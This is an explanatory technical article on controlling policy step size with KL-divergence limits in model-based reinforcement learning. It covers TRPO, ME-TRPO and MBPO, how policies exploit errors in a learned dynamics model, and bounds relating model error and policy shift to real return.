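# Step-size control in model-based policy optimisation: KL limits on policy updates when the dynamics model is inaccurate

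## How a policy is trained inside a learned model, and why the step matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards. It usually needs a great deal of experience. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, mentions a robot hand controller from OpenAI that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube, far more than a physical robot could collect. Model-based policy optimisation is one way to reduce the amount of real experience needed. The agent uses a modest amount of it to learn a model of its environment, then practises mostly inside that model. The model is reliable only near the experience it was learned from, and every change to the agent's behaviour moves it some way from there. The step size is how far the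 behaviour may change before the agent collects fresh data, and it is usually measured with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

### States, rewards and policies

The standard formal description is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent picks an action, for example a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state according to its dynamics, which the agent does not know, and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

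The policy π, usually a neural network, gives a probability distribution over actions in each state. For continuous actions, the network commonly outputs the mean and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the agent samples its action from that distribution.

A good policy earns a high return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so quicker solutions score higher. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A longer horizon gives small model errors more steps to accumulate.

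### The round

A dynamics model is a learned predictor of the next state, and sometimes the reward, from the current state and action. The agent runs its policy in the model instead of the real environment to produce imagined rollouts, which are sequences of simulated states and actions. In principle, it could learn the model once from a fixed batch of data and then fully optimise the policy. Murphy explains that this tends to go wrong because the policy may reach states missing from the data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Because the policy determines what data the agent collects, the remedy is to alternate between collecting data, updating the model and improving the policy.

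One cycle of this alternation is a round. Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced the method known as MBPO, set out a generic version:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add what happened (state, action, next state, reward) to a dataset.
2. Fit the model to the dataset, adjusting it until it gives the observed next states and rewards as high a probability as possible.
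3. Improve the policy inside the model, then return to the first step with the new policy.

The policy that runs in the first step is called the data-collecting policy. The third step may change the policy thousands of times, and each change is a policy update. Some methods also use real data in these updates, but the steps happen in the same order.

Updating the policy inside the model takes computation but no robot time. If a robot acts ten times a second and each round collects 5,000 steps, a round takes a little over eight minutes of robot time, whether the policy then goes through ten updates or ten thousand. A method's sample efficiency, meaning how little real experience it needs to reach a given performance, therefore depends mostly on the number of rounds and the data collected in each. This is why Murphy recommends several policy improvement steps in the model for each batch of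 real data.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Limiting a policy update requires a measure of its size. It makes more sense to compare the policy's action distributions before and after the update than to compare the network's weights, since a tiny change in some weights can transform behaviour and a large change in others may do nothing.

The KL divergence of two distributions P and Q is an average, over values x drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

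KL(P‖Q) = E[ ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) ], with x drawn from P

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Lee (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the distributions generally changes the value. For two bell curves with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4, Lee gets 0.807 nats when averaging over the wide curve and 0.318 when averaging over the narrow one. The divergence is infinite if P gives probability to outcomes that Q rules out. Because a policy has a separate distribution for every state, a method has to average the divergence over states or take the worst case.

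For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ, and means a distance d apart, the formula is short:

KL = d² / (2σ²)

Suppose the old policy applies a torque with mean 2.0 newton-metres and σ = 0.5, and an update raises the mean to 2.5. Then d = 0.5 and KL = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 nats. The KL is the same in both directions because σ is unchanged. It grows with the square of d, so half the change in the mean would give a quarter of the divergence. Halving σ to 0.25 would quadruple the divergence to 2 nats for the same change in the mean. A fixed KL limit therefore permits smaller physical changes as a policy becomes less random, which will matter for exploration. With several action dimensions, d is the straight-line distance between the means. Six joints that each move by half a standard deviation give a total of 0.75 nats, more than the 0.5 nats from one joint moving by a whole standard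 deviation.

A KL divergence of 0.5 nats is a big change for a single update. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators by reinforcement learning, uses Gaussian policies of this kind and examines the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL) across sampled actions. At 0.5 nats the standard deviation is 1, which is roughly a threefold spread in the ratio itself.

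Much of the theory uses a different measure, total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the total variation distance between two policies in some state is 0.05, then no set of actions has become more than five percentage points more or less likely. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

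TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Janner and colleagues use the inequality this way, stating their analysis in terms of total variation but measuring KL in practice. For equal-variance Gaussians, we can check how loose the inequality is, because *Flow-DPPO* also derives the exact total variation, 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

| Distance between means | KL (nats) | Pinsker's upper limit on TV | Exact TV |
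|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5σ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2σ | 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

For small moves, Pinsker's inequality overstates the total variation (TV) by about a quarter, which is tolerable. At 2 nats its bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a statistics paper, recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality beyond that point: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). This gives 0.93 at 2 nats, which is still close to the maximum. Guarantees that rely on Pinsker's inequality are therefore useful only for small moves. Because its bound scales with the square root of the KL, halving the guaranteed TV requires a KL four times smaller.

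### Model exploitation

The model's training data come from the data-collecting policy, so they cover the states and actions which that policy tends to produce. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and some of its predictions will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic. These errors might roughly cancel if the policy chose actions at random, but each update raises the return predicted by the model, so it shifts the policy towards actions with overrated outcomes and away from underrated ones. In the real environment, the agent would see a worse outcome than predicted the first time it tried an overrated action. The model repeats the same false prediction at every visit, so training inside it doesn't correct the error.

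In model exploitation, a policy earns a high return in the model by using the model's mistakes. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. In one imagined rollout, the agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. An algorithm that scores rollouts by their number of steps would rate this one highly. Both *RENEW* and *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, trace the problem to places where there is little data.

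What makes KL a sensible ruler here is a measurement by Janner and colleagues. They trained a model on data from one policy and then carried on optimising the policy without refitting the model, recording the model's error on each of the intermediate policies. The error grew with the KL divergence from the data-collecting policy. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data. So there is no universal KL value at which a model stops being trustworthy, and a limit that is too loose for a model fitted to little data may be needlessly tight later on. (How to turn such a measurement into a bound on the return is a question for "Estimating how far the model can be trusted".)

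Even a very tight limit on policy updates cannot strictly rule out exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where policy A is better than policy B in the real environment but worse in the model. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all its sufficiently close neighbours. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the real environment does and degenerate cases in which every policy scores the same. Considering only near-optimal policies does not remove the problem.

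A trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that the agent relies on its estimate of improvement, is normally a set of this kind. So no KL limit, however small, can guarantee that the model ranks the policies within it correctly. A small limit can still reduce the harm from a wrong choice, because policies that are close together have similar real returns.

The theorem shows that wrong rankings exist, but not that they are large, and they can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and reports a small gap over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the agent predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. This is one fairly simple task, so the result shows that exploitation can be mild, but not how often it is.

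### One update and a whole round

A KL limit, written δ, normally caps the divergence between the policy just before a single update and the policy just after it. The model's accuracy depends instead on the policy shift, which is the divergence between the current policy and the policy that collected the data. The policy shift builds up over all the updates in a round.

The policy shift can build up quickly over repeated updates. For a Gaussian policy with fixed σ and a KL limit of δ = 0.01 per update, each update can move the mean by up to 0.14σ. If ten updates all go in the same direction, the mean ends up 1.4σ from where it began, and the formula above gives a policy shift of 1.0 nat, whereas the ten divergences add up to only 0.1. After a hundred such updates the shift is 100 nats. In general, k updates in a straight line give a shift of k²δ, because the distances add and KL grows with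 the square of the distance. Lee notes that KL doesn't generally satisfy the triangle inequality, so the sum of the separate steps' divergences need not bound the total divergence.

Updates rarely all go in a straight line. The total shift would be nearer kδ if their directions were unrelated, and close to zero if they cancelled out. The straight-line case is still the one to worry about, because a flaw in the model persists until the next refit and rewards movement in the same direction at every update.

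Limiting the size of each update therefore does not limit the total policy shift unless the number of updates is also limited. The difference between limiting each update and limiting the total shift is crucial inside a model, where the policy goes through thousands of updates between batches of real data. It matters little for TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the best-known method with a KL limit, when TRPO collects fresh real data for every update, because each update then starts from the policy that collected the data.

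### The price of small and large moves

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much more real data a smaller KL limit requires. If a good policy lies 20σ from the initial one and σ stays fixed, a limit of 0.5 nats per round lets the policy move at most one σ each round, so it needs at least 20 rounds. At 5,000 steps a round, that is 100,000 real steps, or a little under three hours on the robot above. A limit of 0.005 nats, 100 times smaller, requires at least 200 rounds and about 28 hours, which is ten times as much real data. Both figures assume that every round moves the policy straight toward the target.

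A larger step of 2 nats per round would reduce the minimum to 10 rounds, but only if the model is still accurate two standard deviations from its data. If it isn't, the policy improves in the model but gets worse in reality, and the next round starts from that worse policy. The failed policy still collects data where the model was wrong, so refitting can correct the error. That may be an acceptable risk on a simulated task, but on physical hardware a failed round might break one of the robot's legs.

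Murphy describes the same tension as a game in which one player improves the policy and the other improves the model. If both make tiny adjustments at the same time, the agent uses a lot of real data. If each switches to its best response to the other's last position, learning often becomes unstable. With small policy updates, the agent can mostly rely on the model's predictions but needs many rounds of real data, whereas large updates need fewer rounds if the improvement also holds outside the model.

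## TRPO's small steps, on real data and inside a model

The familiar KL limit of 0.01 nats per update comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO for agents that learn from real experience without a dynamics model. Three years later, ME-TRPO ran the same algorithm with the same limit inside a learned model, where the limit serves a rather different purpose.

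### A surrogate built from old data

TRPO scores candidate policies on data from the current policy, without running each one. The scores use the advantage A(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy from s onward. A positive advantage means the action is better than the current policy's average choice in that state.

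An exact identity connects advantages to the return η of a new policy:

η(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

The inner sum is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. The outer sum weights each state by ρ_new(s), the discounted number of times the new policy visits it. The agent has no data on ρ_new because it hasn't run the new policy yet. TRPO therefore substitutes ρ_old, the old policy's discounted visit counts, which gives the surrogate objective L.

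To estimate L from recorded data, the algorithm multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). If an action has an advantage of 3 and the new policy is twice as likely to take it as the old policy, the weighted advantage is 6.

The substitution can make the surrogate inaccurate. Suppose a walking robot learns to lean further forward because leaning earned more reward in the upright positions it has recorded. The new policy will then often be off balance, in positions that hardly appear in the old data, and the surrogate gives those positions almost no weight. At the old policy itself, L has the same value and gradient as the true return, so a small enough step that raises L will also raise the return, but the gradient doesn't show how small the step has to be.

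### A guarantee that permits almost no movement

Schulman and colleagues answer that question with a lower bound on the true return:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KL_max, where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

If the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most α in every state, the proof can pair a run of one with a run of the other so that they pick the same action at each step with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first step at which the runs disagree. Its error comes only from runs with two or more disagreements, whose probability shrinks with α². Since α² is never more than the KL divergence, a penalty proportional to KL covers the error. The horizon is squared in C because a disagreement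 can occur at any step and affect every later step. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer and raises C from 360ε to 39,600ε.

When the new policy is identical to the old one, the penalty is zero and the two sides of the bound are equal. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above this value must therefore have a higher true return. If the advantages were known exactly, maximising the right-hand side at every update would never lower the true return.

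The algorithm would also barely change the policy. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, an update of 0.01 nats incurs a penalty of 396, but the surrogate can rise by at most about 14. In any one state, a policy change raises the average advantage by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to 0.07 at a KL of 0.01, and the effective horizon is 100 steps. Above about 0.000013 nats, the penalty exceeds the largest possible gain, so the algorithm would never take a larger step. Rescaling the rewards wouldn't help, because ε multiplies both the gain and the penalty.

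For a Gaussian policy, 0.000013 nats corresponds to moving the mean by 0.005σ. The robot in the earlier example, whose good policy lay 20σ away, would need about 4,000 updates, or 23 days of continuous operation at 5,000 real steps per update. A limit of 0.01 nats allows 0.14σ per update, so the robot would need only about 140 updates and 20 hours. Using Pinsker's inequality in the proof, instead of the looser α² ≤ KL, would halve C, but the steps would still be tiny.

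### The update TRPO actually makes

The practical algorithm gives up the guarantee so that it can take steps large enough to be useful. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to pick a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit, KL ≤ δ. Limiting the divergence in every state would be impractical, so they limited its average over the states in the batch. They set δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, from a simulated swimmer with a 364-parameter policy to Atari games with 33,500-parameter policies.

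Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derives the update in full. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the surrogate with respect to the policy network's weights.
2. Approximate the average KL divergence near the old weights by ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights. The matrix H, known as the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the policy's action distributions respond to changes in the weights.
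3. Find the direction H⁻¹g, called the natural gradient. It favours weight changes that raise the surrogate a lot for a given amount of KL.
4. Scale the step so that the approximate KL equals δ, which gives Δ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g.
5. Measure the actual surrogate and the actual average KL at the new weights. If the surrogate hasn't improved or the KL exceeds δ, shrink the step by a fixed factor and measure again.

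For a policy with one weight, the mean of a Gaussian, H is 1/σ² and the step length is σ√(2δ) however large the gradient is, so the gradient sets only the direction. This helps when the model is faulty, because an absurdly high predicted reward doesn't produce a longer step than a modest one. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) uses the same step-length formula to bound how much more often a robot could enter unsafe states after one TRPO update, on the worst-case assumption that every change in behaviour leads somewhere unsafe.

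The procedure ends with a line search, which is needed because the KL formula and the surrogate's gradient are approximations. Without it, Schulman and colleagues saw occasional large steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

For the Atari network, H would have over a billion entries, so TRPO never builds it. Instead, it finds the step direction with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and computing the products on a tenth of the data meant that together they took about as much computation as the gradient.

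Schulman and colleagues also compared TRPO's hard KL limit with the older natural gradient method, which uses the same update direction but a fixed penalty coefficient. They tried several step sizes for the older method, in factors of three, and kept the best. It did well on pole balancing and swimming but never learned to hop or walk forwards, whereas TRPO learned all four tasks. They also tried limiting the maximum KL instead of the average on pole balancing, the only task small enough for this test. Learning was somewhat slower, but the effect was similar.

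That is weak support for treating the two limits as interchangeable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that limiting the average KL divergence does not enforce the limit on the maximum that the theory requires. The average can be 0.01 nats when the policy changes by 1 nat in 1% of the visited states and not at all in the rest. This might not matter much with real data, but in a learned model, that 1% could be exactly where the model is wrong.

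### What the limit protects against

On real data, a KL limit addresses two weaknesses of the surrogate. The surrogate ignores how a policy update changes which states are visited, an error the bound covers directly. It is also noisy, because TRPO estimates advantages from a finite number of runs, and as the policies move apart, the probability ratios give a few recorded actions very large weights. At 0.01 nats, the ratios for a Gaussian policy typically stay within about 15% of 1. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out errors in the estimated advantages, so the limit is a practical but unproven safeguard against noise.

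The safeguard also depends on large batches. TRPO used 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer and a million for each of the hopping and walking robots. Over 200 updates, that comes to 10 million steps for the swimmer and 200 million for each of the others.

The dynamics model adds a separate source of error. The gap between the real return of a new policy and its surrogate score inside a model splits into two parts:

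real return − surrogate = (real return − model return) + (model return − surrogate)

TRPO's bound applies only to the second bracket. The first bracket is zero when the data come from the real environment. With data from a model, the bound still guarantees improvement, but only in the model. The first bracket can then be large and negative even if every update satisfies the KL limit and raises the model return.

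Noise is also less of a problem inside a model, because an algorithm can generate many imagined steps without collecting more real data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, argue that a model-based estimate is likely to stay accurate over a larger neighbourhood of the current policy than the linear approximation behind policy gradients. A limit of 0.01 nats per update might therefore be tighter inside a model than its original purpose requires, yet offer little protection from the model's errors.

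A KL limit can also keep a policy within the region where a learned dynamics model is valid, if it measures from the right policy. Schulman and colleagues note that Levine and Abbeel had already used one for this purpose in 2014. TRPO does not estimate dynamics, but Schulman and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that it be combined with a learned model to reduce the amount of data it needs.

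### ME-TRPO

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) applies TRPO to a policy trained inside a learned model. The baseline used a single neural network as the dynamics model and trained the policy until the predicted return stopped rising. On harder control tasks this was very unstable, because the policy exploited the model's errors. The paper's method, ME-TRPO, replaces the single model with an ensemble, uses TRPO for the policy updates, and adds a rule for when to stop policy training.

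Each round begins in the "real" environment, which in these experiments was itself a physics simulator, MuJoCo. The policy collects 3,000 steps, or 6,000 for a simulated humanoid. The agent adds these to all its earlier data and trains every model in the ensemble on the same dataset. The models differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The reward function is known in advance, so the models only have to predict the next state.

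The policy then trains on imagined rollouts. At every imagined step, the algorithm picks one of the models at random to predict the next state. If the policy relies on one model's mistake, another model will soon be making the predictions, and it may not make the same mistake. Each TRPO update uses 50,000 imagined steps and a KL limit of 0.01.

After every five updates, the algorithm estimates the policy's return in each model separately and calculates the share of models in which it has improved. Training continues while that share is above 70%, which with five models means at least four. If the share falls below 70%, the algorithm allows further updates in case the policy recovers, and ends the round once the policy has failed the check for 25 updates.

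ME-TRPO matched the performance of model-free algorithms, which learn without a model, using about 100 times less real data. Kurutach and colleagues tested it on a simulated swimmer, snake, hopper, half-cheetah, ant and humanoid. The model-free version of TRPO used 50,000 real steps for each update, as many as ME-TRPO used in about 17 rounds. It also had a looser KL limit of 0.05, so tiny steps are unlikely to explain why it needed so much data.

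The saving was shown on runs of only 200 steps for the swimmer and snake and 100 for the others. Janner and colleagues explain that methods of this type used shortened tasks because a model's errors compound over long rollouts. The method also took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor for the swimmer and about 110 for the ant, with most of that time spent training the ensemble.

### Separating the KL limit from everything else

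ME-TRPO's success can't be attributed to the KL limit alone, because the method changed several things at once. The plain version computed the policy's gradient by backpropagation through time, differentiating the predicted return through every step of the model. Over long rollouts these gradients tend to explode or vanish. They also depend on the model's derivatives, but the model is trained only to predict states. TRPO avoids both problems by using the model only as a simulator, as it would use the real environment.

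Kurutach and colleagues compared policy-gradient methods with backpropagation, using a single model. The policy-gradient methods were more stable and ended with much better policies. This held even for the vanilla policy gradient, which has no KL limit, so much of the improvement probably came from the different way of estimating gradients. TRPO did best of the methods they tried, which is some evidence for controlling the step size. But their separate ablations of ME-TRPO varied only the way the ensemble generates rollouts and the stopping rule, one at a time. They kept the KL limit at 0.01, so the ablations don't show what effect a tighter or looser limit would have had.

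A KL limit on every update does not always prevent model exploitation. The clearest example is a swimmer run that trained the policy with TRPO on one model instead of an ensemble. In each round, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

Kurutach and colleagues tried ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models, and performance kept improving with size, most noticeably on the half-cheetah and the ant, whose dynamics are harder to learn. Of the ways they tried to use the ensemble, switching models at random on every step was the most reliable. Averaging the models' predictions, or taking the median, did not stop the policy from exploiting model errors on the half-cheetah, where performance fell late in training. The policy could also overfit to one or more models when the same model was used for a whole rollout.

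All the models in the ensemble learn from the same data, so in a region with no data they may well make the same kind of mistake and agree on a wrong answer, which the check would miss. The check also measures predicted improvement, not how far the policy has moved.

Kurutach and colleagues tried several alternatives to the 70% rule. Judging the policy with only one model, or by its average imagined return, bases the stopping decision on the same predictions that the policy is learning to exploit. Ending each round after a fixed 5 or 50 updates worked well when the number suited the task, but finding the right number takes extra tuning.

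They also tried a test that would be impractical in real use: checking the policy's true return during training and stopping when it no longer improved. Surprisingly, this wasn't the best rule. They found it too cautious, because the policy explored too little and the model ended up poorly trained. An agent that never accepts a temporary drop in return misses the data that a failed policy collects, which helps correct the model.

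### Many small updates, one large shift

The number of updates connects these results to the KL limit. When TRPO collects fresh real data for every update, its average policy shift never exceeds about 0.01 nats. In ME-TRPO, the shift builds up over all the updates in a round. The table applies the earlier arithmetic to a Gaussian policy with fixed σ and a limit of 0.01 nats per update.

| Updates in the round | Furthest the mean can move | Policy shift, all updates in one direction | Policy shift, unrelated directions |
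|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7σ | 0.25 nats | 0.05 nats |
| 25 | 3.5σ | 6.25 nats | 0.25 nats |
| 50 | 7.1σ | 25 nats | 0.5 nats |

The rows match the fixed counts of 5 and 50 updates in the ablation and the 25 updates that ME-TRPO allows after a policy starts failing its check. Those 25 updates could move the policy another 3.5σ, and the published pseudocode has no step that restores the last policy that passed. The figures are upper limits for the straight-line case, and a real round would fall between the last two columns. With δ fixed at 0.01, choosing 50 updates instead of 5 can still increase the total shift by a factor of 100. A fixed count of updates is effectively a crude limit on the policy shift, which is probably why it worked when the number was right.

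ME-TRPO's way of collecting data may partly explain why it could use long rounds. At the start of each real rollout, it draws the policy's standard deviation at random between 0 and 3 (the policy's initial value is 1). It also adds noise to the network's weights, in proportion to how much they changed since the previous round. The data therefore cover a wider range of actions than the policy alone would produce, and a shift of one or two σ may stay within that range. So the KL divergence from the policy at the start of the round can overstate how unfamiliar the new actions are. It does not measure whether the policy reaches new states, which can happen through a long series of individually familiar actions.

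Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between methods that fit an accurate model around the current policy and then change the policy cautiously, and methods that optimise the policy aggressively and rely on accumulated data to correct the model. They say that the motivation for ME-TRPO resembles the cautious approach, but that its implementation does "not strongly enforce the conservative nature of the policy update".

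That seems right, since ME-TRPO keeps all its old data and trains the policy until too few models in the ensemble predict further improvement, as an aggressive method would. The trust region limits each update, but not the total change in the policy between rounds of data collection. Rajeswaran and colleagues later tested a more cautious version, and "Choosing the size of the step" covers the results.

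### What came after

Both algorithms are now mostly of historical interest. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a simpler successor to TRPO from 2017, became the default for large-scale model-free applications, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It avoids TRPO's second-order calculations, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as computationally demanding, but its usual form doesn't limit the KL divergence directly.

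ME-TRPO did not lead model-based methods for long. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) introduced MB-MPO, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to each model in an ensemble, and compared it with ME-TRPO on six simulated tasks. ME-TRPO learned more slowly and ended with worse policies on the more complex tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the original results, because the later comparison used runs of 200 steps on every task, twice the length Kurutach and colleagues had used for their four harder bodies.

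Comparisons from this period need some caution. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the field was poorly standardised and that researchers commonly tested methods on environments they had designed themselves. ME-TRPO's tasks had modified rewards, modified termination rules and shorter runs.

The bigger change came with MBPO, by Janner and colleagues. It keeps an ensemble but starts many short imagined rollouts from states in the real data, so rollout length no longer depends on task length. It places no KL limit between successive policies. MBPO learned from less data than earlier model-based methods, matched the final performance of the best model-free ones, and worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed completely. Researchers are still extending it, for example in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*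 (2025). *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of planning with learned models, takes its baselines from newer methods such as TD-MPC2, BMPC and MR.Q, all published in 2024 or 2025.

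## Estimating how far the model can be trusted

ME-TRPO capped each update at 0.01 nats but didn't tie the total policy shift in a round to the model's accuracy. Setting a cap on the total shift requires an estimate of how much real return a policy could lose, given the model's error and how far the policy has moved from the model's training data. Formulas for this loss exist, but with realistic numbers they are so pessimistic that they rule out almost any step. Measuring the model's error as the policy moves gives a more useful estimate, but only for the task measured.

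### A model that is accurate everywhere

In the simplest case, the model's error is small in every state and for every action, so it doesn't matter where the policy goes. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits the gap between a policy's return in the real environment and its return in such a model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent knows the reward function and ε is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, the lemma becomes:

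|real return − model return| ≤ γε / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps at which the model can be wrong. The other is the most return that a single error can lose, since a wrong next state might eliminate all future reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, returns range from 0 to 100 and the gap can be as large as 99.

That figure is an overestimate. The usual proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step without end, so after 100 steps at ε = 0.01 it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it carries on adding. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the share of probability that the real and predicted state distributions have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of the overlap, so it shrinks towards zero but never passes it. Their bound, again with known rewards, is:

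|real return − model return| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

| Model error ε | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

(γ = 0.99, largest possible return 100)

Lobel and Parr show that this bound is tight without further assumptions by constructing a pair of environments whose returns differ by exactly that much. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step. In the model, it moves with probability ε at each step to a state with no reward. At ε = 0.01, this cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. So even when a model is 99% accurate everywhere, its estimate of a policy's return can be off by half the maximum return.

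### A model that is accurate only near its data

An agent can't check its model everywhere. It can hold back some real data from the data-collecting policy and test the model on that. Janner and colleagues therefore start from two quantities. The model error ε_m is the average total variation distance between predicted and real next states, over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the data-collecting policy in any state. With r_max as the largest absolute reward, their bound for full-length imagined rollouts is:

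real return ≥ model return − C, where C = 2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_maxε_π/(1−γ)

If the new policy's return in the model exceeds the current policy's real return by more than C, the new policy is certain to be better in reality.

The proof compares the new policy's real and imagined runs through the data-collecting policy's real runs, because the model's error is known only on those runs. Going from the new policy's real runs to the data-collecting policy's real runs changes only the policy and adds an error of ε_π per step. Going from there to the new policy's imagined runs changes both the policy and the dynamics and adds ε_m + ε_π per step, so the policy shift counts twice and the model error once.

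These differences accumulate. After t steps, two runs that differ by ε per step can have state distributions up to tε apart, and the discounted sum of tε over all steps gives the factor γ/(1−γ)². The last term in C covers the reward difference that arises because the two policies choose different actions even in the same state. This reward difference doesn't build up from step to step, so the term has only one factor of the horizon.

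Suppose γ is 0.99, the maximum reward is 1, the model error is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the usual TRPO limit. By Pinsker's inequality, ε_π is at most √0.005, or about 0.071.

| Source of the possible loss | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 2γε_m/(1−γ)² | 198 |
| Policy shift, through the states visited | 4γε_π/(1−γ)² | 2,800 |
| Policy shift, through the actions chosen | 4ε_π/(1−γ) | 28 |
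| Total | C | 3,026 |

No return can exceed 100. Even if rewards can be as low as −1, two returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound allows for a loss 15 times larger than the largest possible loss. Shortening the horizon doesn't fix this, because with γ = 0.9, C is about 30 and the maximum return is 10. Applying the bound literally would rule out almost any step.

Most of the 3,026 comes from the policy shift and would remain even if the model were perfect. With ε_m = 0, C is 40,000 × ε_π, which is below 100 only for KL divergences under about 0.0000125 nats. But in a perfect model every policy earns exactly its real return, so no policy update could lose anything through model error. The bound is this loose because its proof uses no information about the model away from the states the data-collecting policy visits, so it must cover a model that fails completely as soon as the updated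 policy leaves them.

The ε_π in the bound is a total variation distance. The supporting lemmas in Janner and colleagues' appendix state their assumptions in KL, but the proofs use total variation. Substituting the KL of 0.01 directly for ε_π would give a C of 598, about five times too small.

### How fast the error really grows

Janner and colleagues replaced the worst-case assumption with the experiment mentioned earlier, which tracked a model's error as the policy moved away from the data-collecting policy. With more training data, the whole curve of error against KL started lower, as anyone would expect. It also rose more slowly, which is more interesting, because it means the extra data made the model better in places that the data-collecting policy hadn't visited much. They summarised this with the slope of the curve at zero shift and used a straight line to estimate the model's error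 under a new policy:

error under the new policy ≈ ε_m + slope × ε_π

In these terms, the worst-case theorem assumes a slope of 2. If the measured slope were 0.1 (my numbers here and below are only for illustration), the model's error under the new policy would be about 0.017 instead of 0.151. Because this is the error on the new policy's own states, the proof no longer has to use the data-collecting policy as an intermediate step, so C reduces to 2γr_max × 0.017/(1−γ)², or about 338.

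That is nine times smaller than 3,026 but still useless as a guarantee. The case for using a model is much stronger with a measured slope, but over a full-length rollout, even a small error per step adds up to too much. Janner and colleagues responded by shortening the rollouts, which also changes the bound. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) derives another bound for short rollouts, but an agent can't compute that one either, because it depends on the unknown real dynamics.

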